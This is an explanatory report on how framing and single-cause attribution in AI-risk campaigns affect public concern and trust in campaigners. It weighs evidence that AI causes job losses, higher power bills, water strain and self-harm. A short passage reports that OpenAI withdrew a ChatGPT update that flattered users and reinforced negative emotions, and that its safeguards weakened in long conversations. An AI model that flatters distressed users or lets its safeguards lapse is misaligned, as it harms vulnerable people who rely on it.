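# How framing and attribution in public AI-risk messages affect trust and concern

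## What do framing, attribution and trust mean, and how are their effects measured?

People who warn the public about artificial intelligence (AI) differ over how much to blame on it. One campaigner says that AI caused the layoffs at a particular insurance company's call centre. Another says that AI is behind unemployment, higher power bills and distress among teenagers, and that it may one day lead to human extinction. A journalist could at least try to check the first campaigner's claim with the company. The second campaigner has made four claims, with very different amounts of evidence behind them. Blaming many different harms on one cause is a single-cause attribution. It may reach more people, since more will recognise one of the harms from their own lives, but the campaigner may also lose the trust of anyone who thinks one of the claims is false. Researchers in psychology, communication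 and political science have studied choices like these for decades, mostly on subjects such as poverty, crime and climate change, and more recently on AI.

These studies measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse. Concern is how worried people say they are about a risk, which differs from how likely they think it is. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% may worry more than someone who puts it at 30%. Mobilisation is acting on a concern, for example by signing a petition or writing to a representative. Trust is willingness to rely on a named person or body. The same person may trust university scientists, have doubts about campaigners and distrust AI companies, so a general question about "trust in AI" cannot measure whether a warning reduced trust in the person who gave it.

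### Framing

Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its aspects stand out over others. James Druckman sorted the research on it into two kinds. The first, which *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) calls equivalency framing, describes the same facts in different words. In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72%. Another 155 students had the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die for certain, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody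 would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, although 200 people would survive in both versions. An AI version would compare "AI played a part in 5% of layoffs" with "95% of layoffs had nothing to do with AI".

Most disputes about AI messages concern emphasis framing, in which speakers make different statements that stress different considerations. In one of Druckman's examples, people's views on a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether they hear about free speech or public safety. The usual definition comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in *Framing* (Entman, 1993) that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. During the cold war, American news reports often treated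 a foreign civil war as the problem, communist rebels as its cause, atheistic aggression as the moral fault and US support for the other side as the remedy.

A causal claim is therefore only one part of a frame, and changing the harm tends to change the other parts too. A warning about the call centre suggests that an employer is at fault and perhaps that a law on severance pay is needed. An extinction message, which says that AI could end humanity or permanently escape human control, suggests that developers are reckless and perhaps that their work should be halted. If readers respond differently to the two messages, the difference may be due to the harm, the party blamed or the remedy. To isolate the effect of attribution, a researcher has to keep the rest of the message the same.

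Entman also warned against assuming that an audience adopts the frame an analyst finds in a text, because readers bring their own beliefs. The order of survey questions can shift what respondents have in mind. Druckman cites a classic American survey in which 36% of people would let communist reporters into the United States to report the news as they saw it. The figure rose to 73% among those first asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters. Likewise, asking about lost jobs before asking about trust in an AI campaigner frames the question about trust.

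### Causes and culprits

Causal attribution is a claim that a particular cause produced a harm, wholly or in part. Responsibility attribution is a claim about who is to blame for the harm or who should fix it. People who agree on the cause can still disagree about responsibility. If software replaced call-centre staff, for example, they might blame the employer, the software's developer, the government for failing to act, or the workers for not retraining.

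Much of the research on responsibility goes back to the political scientist Shanto Iyengar. His *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989) separated responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for relieving it. *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991) then distinguished episodic news, which covers a particular case or event, from thematic news, which gives general evidence and trends. Iyengar showed people edited television reports on subjects that included crime, terrorism, poverty and unemployment. In one set, the episodic version followed a person or family in hardship, and the thematic version showed no individual poor people. Viewers of the thematic reports tended to blame society, including factors such as failed government programmes or economic conditions, while viewers of the episodic reports were more likely to blame the poor. Journalists and politicians had expected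 the opposite. Ronald Reagan had complained about television interviews with "some fellow out in South Succotash" who had lost his job, assuming such stories would hurt him.

The finding is less firm than its fame suggests. Ostfeld and Mutz (2014), in *Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News*, pointed out that Iyengar took his reports from real broadcasts, so the two versions differed in many ways besides whether they featured a single case. His results also varied considerably between comparisons, and his evidence that blame changes people's views of policies and leaders was mainly correlational. Springer and Harwood (2014), in *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes*, wrote that the results on crime, poverty and unemployment ran in the predicted direction but were not statistically significant.

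Ostfeld and Mutz then ran a more controlled test, on immigration, with a national sample of White Americans. They kept the news story the same but varied whether it identified a victim and how closely that victim resembled the reader. Support for policies that would help victims rose only when the story identified someone who closely resembled the reader, and it fell when the identified victim was unlike the reader. On that evidence, a story about one dismissed call-centre worker could turn readers against the employer or against the worker, depending on how closely the worker resembles them.

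In late 2018, General Motors announced that it would close five plants. President Trump and the unions blamed the company, the company cited changing market conditions, and some industry experts pointed to the cost of Trump's tariffs. In the summer of 2020, Brutger and Guisinger (2021, *Framing Layoffs*) gave almost 6,000 people in the United States and Canada news accounts that explained the closures in different ways. Respondents readily shifted blame from the company to the government. The explanations also changed support for trade policy, but not for unemployment benefits or retraining.

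Brutger and Guisinger note that a common explanation in such coverage is that the company is merely adapting to new technology or to a crisis, with no decision-maker named. "AI caused the layoffs" also leaves out the decision-maker, so an advocate who says it to raise alarm about AI may be giving the employer an excuse. This is an inference from the case of car plants, but it is a reason to ask people separately about cause and blame.

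### What it takes to say that AI caused something

A claim that one thing caused another carries a claim about what would have happened without it. Scientists who study extreme weather put numbers on this. Let P1 be the probability of an event in the world as it is, and P0 its probability in a world without the suspected cause. Two figures follow:

- risk ratio = P1 / P0
- fraction of attributable risk = 1 − P0 / P1

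Suppose a river had a 1% chance of a severe flood in any year before the climate warmed, and has a 4% chance now. The risk ratio is 4 / 1 = 4, meaning the flood is four times as likely. The fraction of attributable risk is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Over a thousand years of the warmer climate, we would expect about 40 such floods instead of 10. The extra 30 are three quarters of the total, although we couldn't tell which 30 they were. Other causes can still account for more than the remaining quarter. If the flood also needed a paved-over floodplain, paving could have a fraction of 0.75 too, because both conditions had to be present. Since fractions for different causes can add up to more than one, "AI caused it" and "high interest rates caused it" do not necessarily conflict.

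The hard part is estimating P0. Climate scientists can run a model of the atmosphere many times with and without added greenhouse gases and check the results against long weather records. No one has a comparable model of the labour market without AI. One could compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. If 3% of support staff lost their jobs in a year at the first group and 2% at the second, the ratio would be 1.5 and the fraction one third. But those figures would measure AI's effect only if the firms were otherwise alike, and a firm that buys AI systems may already have been looking for ways to cut costs. The employer's own explanation does not settle whether AI caused the job losses either, since employers have reasons to prefer some explanations to others.

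Other harms are also difficult to attribute, to different degrees. Power bills are perhaps the easiest case, because an analyst can estimate what a region's electricity would cost without its data centres. A teenager's distress usually has several possible causes, some of which began before the teenager used a chatbot. Human extinction has never happened, so any probability for it is a judgement rather than a measured rate. Claims that AI caused a harm therefore seldom come with a figure like 0.75. Experiments on how the public reacts to climate attribution mostly test a claim with stronger evidence than campaigners can usually offer for claims about AI.

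### Three kinds of backlash

Critics of single-cause attribution often say that it will backfire, which can mean three different things. One is belief reversal, in which a message moves people's views away from what it argues. Researchers test for this by asking people who read the message and people who did not about the belief itself. The message has backfired if its readers are less worried about AI than the other group, but has only failed to persuade if the two groups give the same answers. A reversal may not show up in the average if one party's supporters become more worried and the other's become less worried.

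Loss of messenger trust means that people think less of whoever gave the message, whatever they think of its content. Questions about AI don't measure this, because a reader may become more worried about power bills and also convinced that the campaigner exaggerates. The survey has to ask about the campaigner by name or description, and the comparison group has to see the same campaigner making a narrower claim. Without that comparison, a drop in trust might only mean that people dislike campaigners.

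Political counter-mobilisation happens when opponents organise against a campaign, whatever the wider public thinks. Surveys of ordinary adults won't capture a company paying lobbyists or a legislator drafting a bill to block state regulation, so researchers have to use spending disclosures, advertising, votes and dates. They also have to ask whether the opponents would have organised anyway, because they cannot randomly assign campaigns to countries. Legislators may react fiercely to a campaign even when a survey finds nobody turning against the messenger, and the reverse is also possible.

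### How a survey experiment works

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to different messages and compare their later answers. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics, prior worry and everything else, including traits nobody measured. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the difference is an effect of the message. An ordinary poll cannot show that a message had an effect. If readers of extinction warnings are more worried than other people, the warnings may have worried them, or worried people may seek out warnings.

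How to interpret a result depends on details of the experiment's design. In Springer and Harwood's experiment on Social Security, the comparison group read about personality genes in bees, which gave a baseline unaffected by any argument about Social Security. Two other articles described a retired chief executive and a man leaving work with memory problems, and the researchers checked whether readers saw one man as more typical of older people than the other. Readers judged them equally typical, so the intended contrast had failed. Brutger and Guisinger removed respondents who typed gibberish in answer to a question asked before the study. Excluding people based on their answers after the message is riskier, because the message itself may affect who stops paying attention.

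Preregistration means that researchers publicly file their hypotheses, outcome measures and planned analysis before they see the data. Readers can then see how many outcomes the team planned to test. If a message has no effect and a team tests twenty unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A team that reports only the positive result will mislead readers, even if it made nothing up.

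Statistical significance concerns whether a difference between two groups is likely to be chance, not how big it is. Effect size is commonly measured by dividing the difference by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers. Suppose that trust in a campaigner is rated from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and that the average is 4.00 after a narrow claim and 3.85 after a sweeping one. The effect is 0.15 / 1.5 = 0.1 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, an effect of the same size would lower the share who trust the campaigner from 50% to about 45%.

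Most survey experiments measure effects within minutes of the message, which is a weakness because those effects may not last. An emphasis frame works by making people think more about some considerations than others, and within a week other news or an opponent's reply may have shifted their attention. Only a second survey of the same people, days or weeks later, can show whether the effect lasted, and some respondents will have dropped out by then. Experiments that show people a single message can also underestimate effects, because people see a real campaign many times. A loss of trust too small to notice after one message might build up after twenty.

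### How many people it takes

Small effects need large samples. For two equal groups, the number of people in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold (two-sided), and 0.842 comes from the wish for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With d = 0.1 this gives 2 × 7.85 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group. A test of three messages against a control group would need about 6,280. An effect of 0.2 needs only a quarter as many people, about 390 per group, because the effect size enters the formula squared.

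Many message tests are far smaller. Springer and Harwood had 197 students in four groups of about 50, so they could reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it was at least about 0.56 standard deviations. A test with 200 people per group has about a 17% chance of detecting a true loss of trust of 0.1 standard deviations. If such a test found an estimated difference of zero between a sweeping claim about AI and a narrow one, its 95% confidence interval would still run from a loss of about 0.2 standard deviations to a gain of the same size. We could conclude only that the sweeping claim did not cause a large loss of trust. With 1,570 people per group, the interval would extend about 0.07 either way, which would exclude a loss of 0.1. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between the trust lost by one party's supporters and the other's would take about four times as many people in total,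 around 12,600, if the sample had equal numbers of each.

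## Which harms are blamed on AI, and how well do the claims hold up?

Advocates take less of a risk in blaming AI for a harm if the claim holds up when checked. Three harms that AI is said to be causing now come up often in public argument: lost jobs, higher power bills and strained water supplies near data centres, and self-harm or delusion among people who use chatbots. The evidence comes from sources as different as payroll records, electricity auctions and court files. For each harm, some claims hold up well and others do not.

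### Job losses

The most quoted figures on AI and layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. Every month it counts announced job cuts and sorts them by the reason employers gave. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, about 21% of the total, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), an article on a German investor site. International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026) puts the figure for all of 2025 at 54,836.

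Employers make the claim, and Challenger, an outplacement firm, passes it on. No government agency counts job losses caused by AI. The monthly numbers also fluctuate more than they probably would if they tracked real automation. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, which suggests that a few large announcements drive the series. Some of those announcements concern jobs that will not disappear for years. In November, Procter & Gamble said that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) that Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate had "alluded to, if not explicitly tied" large cuts to AI.

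Wider figures do not show a wave of layoffs. Announced cuts for all reasons were down 41% on the same months of 2025. In one week at the end of November, 181,000 Americans made a first claim for unemployment benefit, the lowest number since 1969. Even so, that week's claims exceeded the number of jobs employers said they would cut because of AI in eleven months. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that her firm was not seeing workers replaced in large numbers.

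Critics accuse some employers of "AI washing", which means blaming AI for job cuts made for other reasons. Employers have a motive to do this, since investors may prefer a firm that is automating to one that hired too many people or is losing customers. For example, when Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, it told staff that AI was a transformative technology that let companies move faster. Days later, the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least not yet, and attributed them to culture. People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) cites a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which found that 11% of employers using AI had reduced staff over the previous year. Only a fraction of those named AI as a major reason.

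None of this shows that most cuts attributed to AI are AI washing. *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), from King's College London, describes a poll of 506 UK employers in which 22% said they had made people redundant or hired fewer because of AI. Employers have less to gain from saying this to a pollster than to investors. Andy Challenger has also said that firms are moving money from salaries to AI whether or not the software can do the work. Jobs cut for that reason would have survived without AI, so AI caused the losses even though it didn't replace the workers.

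A count of layoffs also misses people whom firms never hired, and the best evidence of an effect concerns them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, which covered 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of US firms. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the more exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other group (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), although the actual fall was about 11%.

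The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring. Experienced workers in the same occupations have seen nothing comparable, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job displacement across the economy. The study's first version, in August 2025, became famous for a figure of 13%, which came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to each firm. On the simpler measure, the gap was already 15% then. A campaigner who says the damage has grown "from 13% to 19%" is comparing two different measures.

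Attributing the 19% to AI requires assuming that young workers in exposed jobs would have done as well as other young workers without the release of ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim this. They call their results descriptive and list several reasons for caution: the two groups of occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Critics have proposed other causes; Google economists, for example, blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026). But the gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for exposure to rate rises, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked.

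Remote work is a more serious rival explanation for the decline in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Occupations that AI can help with are mostly ones people can do from home, and the rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners at a distance, which gives firms a reason to hire experienced people instead. When the two explanations were tested separately, a large increase in exposure to either one (two standard deviations) went with a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When both were in the same model, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank sharply, often becoming indistinguishable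 from zero. The timing also supports the remote-work explanation. As Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out, junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Joshua Mask (2026), an economist at Temple University, separately found lower earnings among new workers in remote-friendly occupations and no consistent harm in AI-exposed ones.

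Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of hiring up to 2025, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure the number of young people employed up to mid-2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found remains after controlling for remote work. They also find that the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them, which remote work alone would not predict. Lambert and Schindler say they have not ruled out strong effects of AI. Both sides could be partly right, because work that a firm has already divided into pieces for people at home may be easier to hand to software.

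On this evidence, an advocate can say that AI may well be reducing entry-level hiring in some occupations, but current data contradict the claim that AI is causing mass unemployment. The best-known forecast of that kind came in 2025 from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Bobby Duffy of King's College London says Amodei has since given a more hopeful account, but 56% of the UK public agreed with the original prediction in April 2026. The same respondents were more cautious in explaining the decline in entry-level vacancies that had already happened, which 31% attributed to a combination of causes and only 10% attributed mainly to AI.

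### Electricity and water

Residents, consumer advocates and politicians of both US parties say that data centres are raising household power bills. One region has an unusually good estimate of what costs would have been without data centres. PJM, the company that runs the grid in all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern states, holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand is highest. Its auction for 2025–26 cost $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion the year before. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, recalculated the result without the demand from data centres, and the cost came out $9.3 billion lower. By this estimate, data centres accounted for about 63% of the auction's cost.

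This result is strong, but it covers only payments for availability, which are one part of a bill. The monitor's other reruns showed that PJM's own rules had also raised the cost. The result also covers all data centres, including those that store photographs or stream films. Households were still affected, as New Jersey's regulator told customers in early 2025 that typical bills would rise by 17% to 20% that June and named the auction as the main reason.

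Nationally, however, Wiser and colleagues (2025) found in *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* that prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in states where demand grew more. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so a large new customer can spread that cost over more units of electricity. Prices go up when demand outruns the supply of power plants and lines, as it did in PJM's auction, or when a utility builds equipment for a data centre and charges everyone for it. Wiser and colleagues attribute more of the national increase to ageing poles and wires, natural gas prices, and storms and wildfires. Their data stop in 2024, before much of the current building boom, so the national pattern may have changed.

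In a report requested by Congress, Shehabi and colleagues (2024) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of the US total. Servers with the specialised chips used for AI consumed a little over 40 terawatt-hours, around 1% of the US total, not counting cooling. They projected that all data centres together would use between 6.7% and 12% of US electricity by 2028.

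Water claims are more often wrong, and the errors can be enormous. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that US data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water on site in 2023. Americans withdraw more than a trillion litres a day, so a year of on-site use equals less than two hours of national withdrawals. This comparison is rough, because much of the withdrawn water later flows back. The power stations that supply the data centres consumed perhaps twelve times as much as the data centres did on site. Even with that water included, these figures give little support to the claim that AI is draining the country's water.

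Data centres' water use can still be a real problem for a town. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the municipal water supply in 2021. Residents learned this only after the city gave up a court fight to keep the figure from *The Oregonian* newspaper. This water use predates ChatGPT, so the case shows how data centres can affect a town but provides little evidence about chatbots.

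The most prominent correction concerns Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a widely read book about OpenAI. It stated that a data centre Google had planned for Cerrillos, a town in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the whole local population. The writer Andy Masley noticed that the figure confused litres with cubic metres, and he put the data centre's use at about a fifth of the population's. Hao accepted that the units were wrong. A fifth of a town's water consumption would still merit public argument during a drought, and the people of Cerrillos had already been arguing about the project. The exaggerated figure gave critics a reason to dismiss that argument.

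Estimates of water use per chatbot query differ by a factor of about two thousand. *The Washington Post*, working with a university researcher, reported in 2024 that GPT-4 used 519 millilitres to write a 100-word email. Google said in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.26 millilitres. The larger figure was for an older model and a longer task, and it included water used at power stations, which Google left out. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) objects that measuring water and energy per query makes individual users seem responsible for companies' decisions.

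### Self-harm and delusion

Claims that chatbots contributed to a death usually come from bereaved families and their lawyers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied that its product had caused the death. It said that he had been at risk long before, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

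Lawsuits can bring out evidence that is otherwise unavailable. Chat logs show exactly what the software wrote and when, and internal documents may show what the company knew. But a log cannot show what the teenager would have done without the chatbot. Court rulings also establish less than headlines imply. When a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's case to go ahead in May 2025, she had to assume at that stage that the alleged facts were true, and she made no finding about the cause of death. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, so no jury decided the question. Even a verdict for a family would mean only that the product more likely than not contributed to one death. It would not establish how many other deaths chatbots had contributed to or prevented.

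Population data can easily miss a small effect. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If chatbots had contributed to a hundred of those deaths, the total would be 0.2% higher, and it often changes by more than that from year to year for other reasons. Neither a flat national suicide rate nor a rising one would therefore prove whether chatbots contribute to suicides.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to about 1.2 million people and 560,000 people. These figures measure how many distressed people talk to ChatGPT, not whether the conversations made them better or worse, though many readers took the figures as a measure of harm. Around 5% of American adults report serious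 thoughts of suicide in any year, so a product with that many users will inevitably have many users with such thoughts.

It is similarly hard to tell whether chatbots cause delusions, which news reports often call "AI psychosis". Someone entering a manic episode may sleep little and type to a chatbot all night, so the heavy use may be a symptom. A chatbot that agrees with everything could also sustain a delusion that would otherwise have faded. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know when symptoms began and compare similar people with different levels of use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) came closer than most studies by randomly assigning 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but this is a correlation because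 they chose how much to use it. The study was also much too small to detect anything as rare as psychosis or suicide.

A more limited claim about chatbot design is better supported. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after finding that it flattered users and could reinforce negative emotions. That August it acknowledged that its safeguards sometimes became less reliable in long conversations, which distressed people are likely to have. An advocate can cite these admissions without claiming to know how many people were harmed. Nobody has yet produced the evidence needed to show that chatbots are driving a rise in teenage suicide.

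### Errors in both directions

A leaflet saying "AI is taking our jobs, raising our bills, draining our water and killing our children" would give readers no way to tell how well each claim is supported. The claim about bills has a good regional estimate behind it. The claim about jobs holds only for some young workers, and even that is disputed. The claim about water is mostly false outside particular towns, and the claim about children rests on individual tragedies whose number is unknown.

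People sometimes blame AI for what ordinary software does. In *AI Is Everyone's New Favorite Scapegoat*, the blogger cyberriskwitch describes a patient who complained online that staff at a doctor's surgery would not speak to patients until they had checked in with "AI". The system was ordinary check-in software of a type that clinics have used for more than a decade. This is a single anecdote, but the mistake is easy to make now that companies advertise all sorts of software as AI.

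Companies have reasons to err the other way. In 2023 families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth Group, a US health insurer, alleging that an algorithm called nH Predict had cut off care that their doctors had approved. The insurer denied wrongdoing and said that the tool only guided staff, who made every decision. The lawsuit was still going on in April 2026, when Killoran and Park (2026) discussed it in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*. The families' best-known figure, an error rate of 90%, also needs care, because it is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and by the families' own account fewer than 1% of patients appealed. If so, appeals have proved less than 1% of all denials wrong, and the accuracy of the rest is unknown. A company's claim that its AI did not cause harm can therefore be as hard to check as an accusation that it did, and the company usually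 holds the records. Maitra and colleagues add that companies can shift responsibility without denying anything. For instance, Character.AI reminds users that the chatbot is not a real person, which makes users, including lonely teenagers, responsible for keeping that in mind.

Killoran and Park argue that blaming AI is useful even when it is aimed at the wrong target. Scholars have tended to treat it as scapegoating, because software has no moral responsibility and blaming it protects the people who built or bought it. Killoran and Park agree that only people and institutions can be responsible. But they regard public blame as a kind of diagnostic reading, which shows that something has gone wrong and gives a hint of where. They sort it into three kinds:

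- Ignorance: people say that they do not know how the system reached its result, which points to a lack of explanation.
- Diminished control: people say that they were overruled or could not intervene, which points to an institution that has handed over too much authority.
- Condemnation: people say that the system did something that should never be allowed, which points to a breach of shared norms and perhaps to several legal duties at once.

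The patient at the surgery is an example of the second kind. No AI was involved, but the complaint accurately described what mattered to the patient, which was that the clinic had put a machine between patients and staff and offered no way round it. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs that their employer would have made anyway may still be right that nobody has given them an honest reason.

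Killoran and Park make this argument in an opinion piece and do not test whether institutions that read blame in this way fix more problems. Their argument is also a better reason to listen to misdirected blame than to repeat it. A clinic manager who investigates the complaint can put a person back on the front desk. A campaigner who repeats it as a story about AI will send legislators after the wrong software, and the clinic can truthfully answer that it does not use AI.

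## Why might blaming many harms on one cause cost an advocate trust?

The leaflet that blames AI for lost jobs, higher bills, drained water and the deaths of children mixes stronger claims with weaker ones, but few readers will check any of them. Most will judge it by other signs, such as how many things the writer blames on AI, whether another explanation comes to mind, and what the writer seems to want. Some findings from psychology and marketing research on how people use such signs suggest that blaming many harms on one cause will make readers trust the writer less, and others suggest that readers will find it persuasive.

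### A source that always gives the same answer

"AI did it" tells listeners little if the speaker would have said so anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how little. Let p be the chance, before anyone speaks, that AI caused a harm. Let h be how often a campaigner blames AI for harms it caused, and f how often the campaigner blames it for harms it did not cause. After an accusation, the chance that AI caused the harm is

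h × p / (h × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose, for illustration, that AI caused 20 out of 100 harms. Two campaigners each blame AI for 95% of those 20, but the careful one also blames AI for 10% of the other harms, while the sweeping one blames it for 80% of them.

| | Careful campaigner | Sweeping campaigner |
|---|---|---|
| Correct accusations | 19 | 19 |
| False accusations | 8 | 64 |
| All accusations | 27 | 83 |
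| Chance that an accusation is correct | 70% | 23% |

Listeners who start out 20% confident that AI caused a harm should move to about 70% when the careful campaigner blames AI, but only to about 23% when the sweeping one does. Both campaigners correctly blame AI in the same 19 cases, but the sweeping one also blames it in 64 cases where it wasn't the cause.

Listeners seldom know which kind of campaigner they are hearing, but they can use the same rule to guess. Suppose they think the two kinds are equally likely. The careful kind blames AI for 27% of harms and the sweeping kind for 83%, so a single accusation lowers the chance that this campaigner is careful from 50% to 27 / (27 + 83), or about 25%. After four accusations about unrelated harms, as in the leaflet, the chance is about 1%.

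That collapse depends on listeners thinking each accusation had only a 20% chance of being true. If they had thought each was 90% likely, the four accusations would lower their estimate of the chance that the campaigner is careful only to about 42%. Supporters may already find the accusations likely, so a campaigner who tests the leaflet on them may see little sign of trouble.

If one accusation later turns out to be false, the chance that the campaigner is careful drops from 50% to 11%. If it turns out to be true, the chance stays at 50%, because careful and careless campaigners would both have made it. The chance rises most, to 82%, when a campaigner declines to blame AI for a harm that AI did not cause.

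The rule describes an ideal reasoner, and people don't do these calculations when they read a leaflet. But it shows that an advocate can lose trust without listeners reversing their beliefs. The sweeping campaigner's accusation still moved listeners slightly towards blaming AI, from 20% to 23%, but it also gave them a reason to pay less attention next time.

### Rival explanations

Many listeners can name other causes of layoffs or high bills. *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) uses a wet lawn to illustrate the effect of a rival cause. The owner of a new sprinkler system finds the grass wet in the morning and concludes that the sprinklers worked. The owner then reads in the newspaper that it rained overnight and becomes less sure.

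A made-up example shows why this is reasonable. Suppose the sprinklers work on half of all nights, it rains on 30% of nights whether or not they work, and nothing else wets the grass. Finding the grass wet then raises the chance that the sprinklers worked from 50% to about 77%, and learning that it rained returns it to 50%. Khemlani and Oppenheimer call a return to the starting point "explaining away" and a fall below it "discounting", though other researchers often use the words interchangeably.

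The social psychologist Harold Kelley's discounting principle, from the early 1970s, holds that people who already know of a sufficient cause for an event see no need for another. The principle predicts that people who have read about high interest rates or remote work will blame AI less for weak hiring. They may also decide that a campaigner who mentions only AI is ignorant or hiding something. This is an inference, because research on discounting mostly concerns people's beliefs about causes rather than their opinions of the person who names them.

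People discount less consistently than Kelley's principle implies. In a 1998 review, John McClure pointed out that many experiments had used a single scale with the person at one end and the situation at the other, so respondents could not move towards one cause without moving away from the other. Many of the effects disappeared when researchers asked about each cause separately. Khemlani and Oppenheimer accept that discounting does not happen everywhere, but they still consider it pervasive and note that later experiments have avoided the flaw. A poll that makes people choose between AI and interest rates as the cause of a harm would have the same flaw.

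Sometimes people should not discount one cause at all when they learn of another. Michael Morris and Richard Larrick showed in 1995 that how much discounting is justified depends partly on whether the causes are independent. For example, a company that is losing customers may buy AI systems to save money, so news of falling sales can make it more likely that AI also contributed to its layoffs. Discounting can also help the advocate, because people who already blame AI have less reason to blame interest rates.

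### Weak claims beside strong ones

Audiences often behave as if they were averaging the strength of a message's arguments rather than adding it up, so a modest argument can weaken a strong case. Suppose that readers would rate the leaflet's claim about power bills 8 out of 10 and its claim about water 3. The second claim would help a little if they added the ratings, but averaging them lowers the case from 8 to 5.5. *"Top 10" reasons* (2016) reports experiments in which adding mildly favourable reasons to very persuasive ones made a message less persuasive.

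Irrelevant information can weaken the effect of useful evidence on people's judgments. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley named this the dilution effect in 1981, after finding that people made less extreme predictions about a stranger when useless details accompanied a useful one. James Shanteau had demonstrated something similar in 1975 with coloured beads. An experimenter drew beads from one of two boxes, replacing each bead after drawing it. Box A was 70% white and 30% red, and Box B was the reverse. After two white beads, participants estimated a 69% chance on average that the beads came from Box A. The next two beads were one white and one red, which should not have changed the estimate because that pair is equally likely to come from either box. But the average estimate fell to 64%, and then to about 61% after another such pair.

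On this evidence, a leaflet that adds a vague complaint about AI to a well-supported one may leave readers less convinced overall that AI is a problem, or with a lower opinion of the campaigner. The bead evidence gives no reason to expect readers to doubt the claim about power bills itself.

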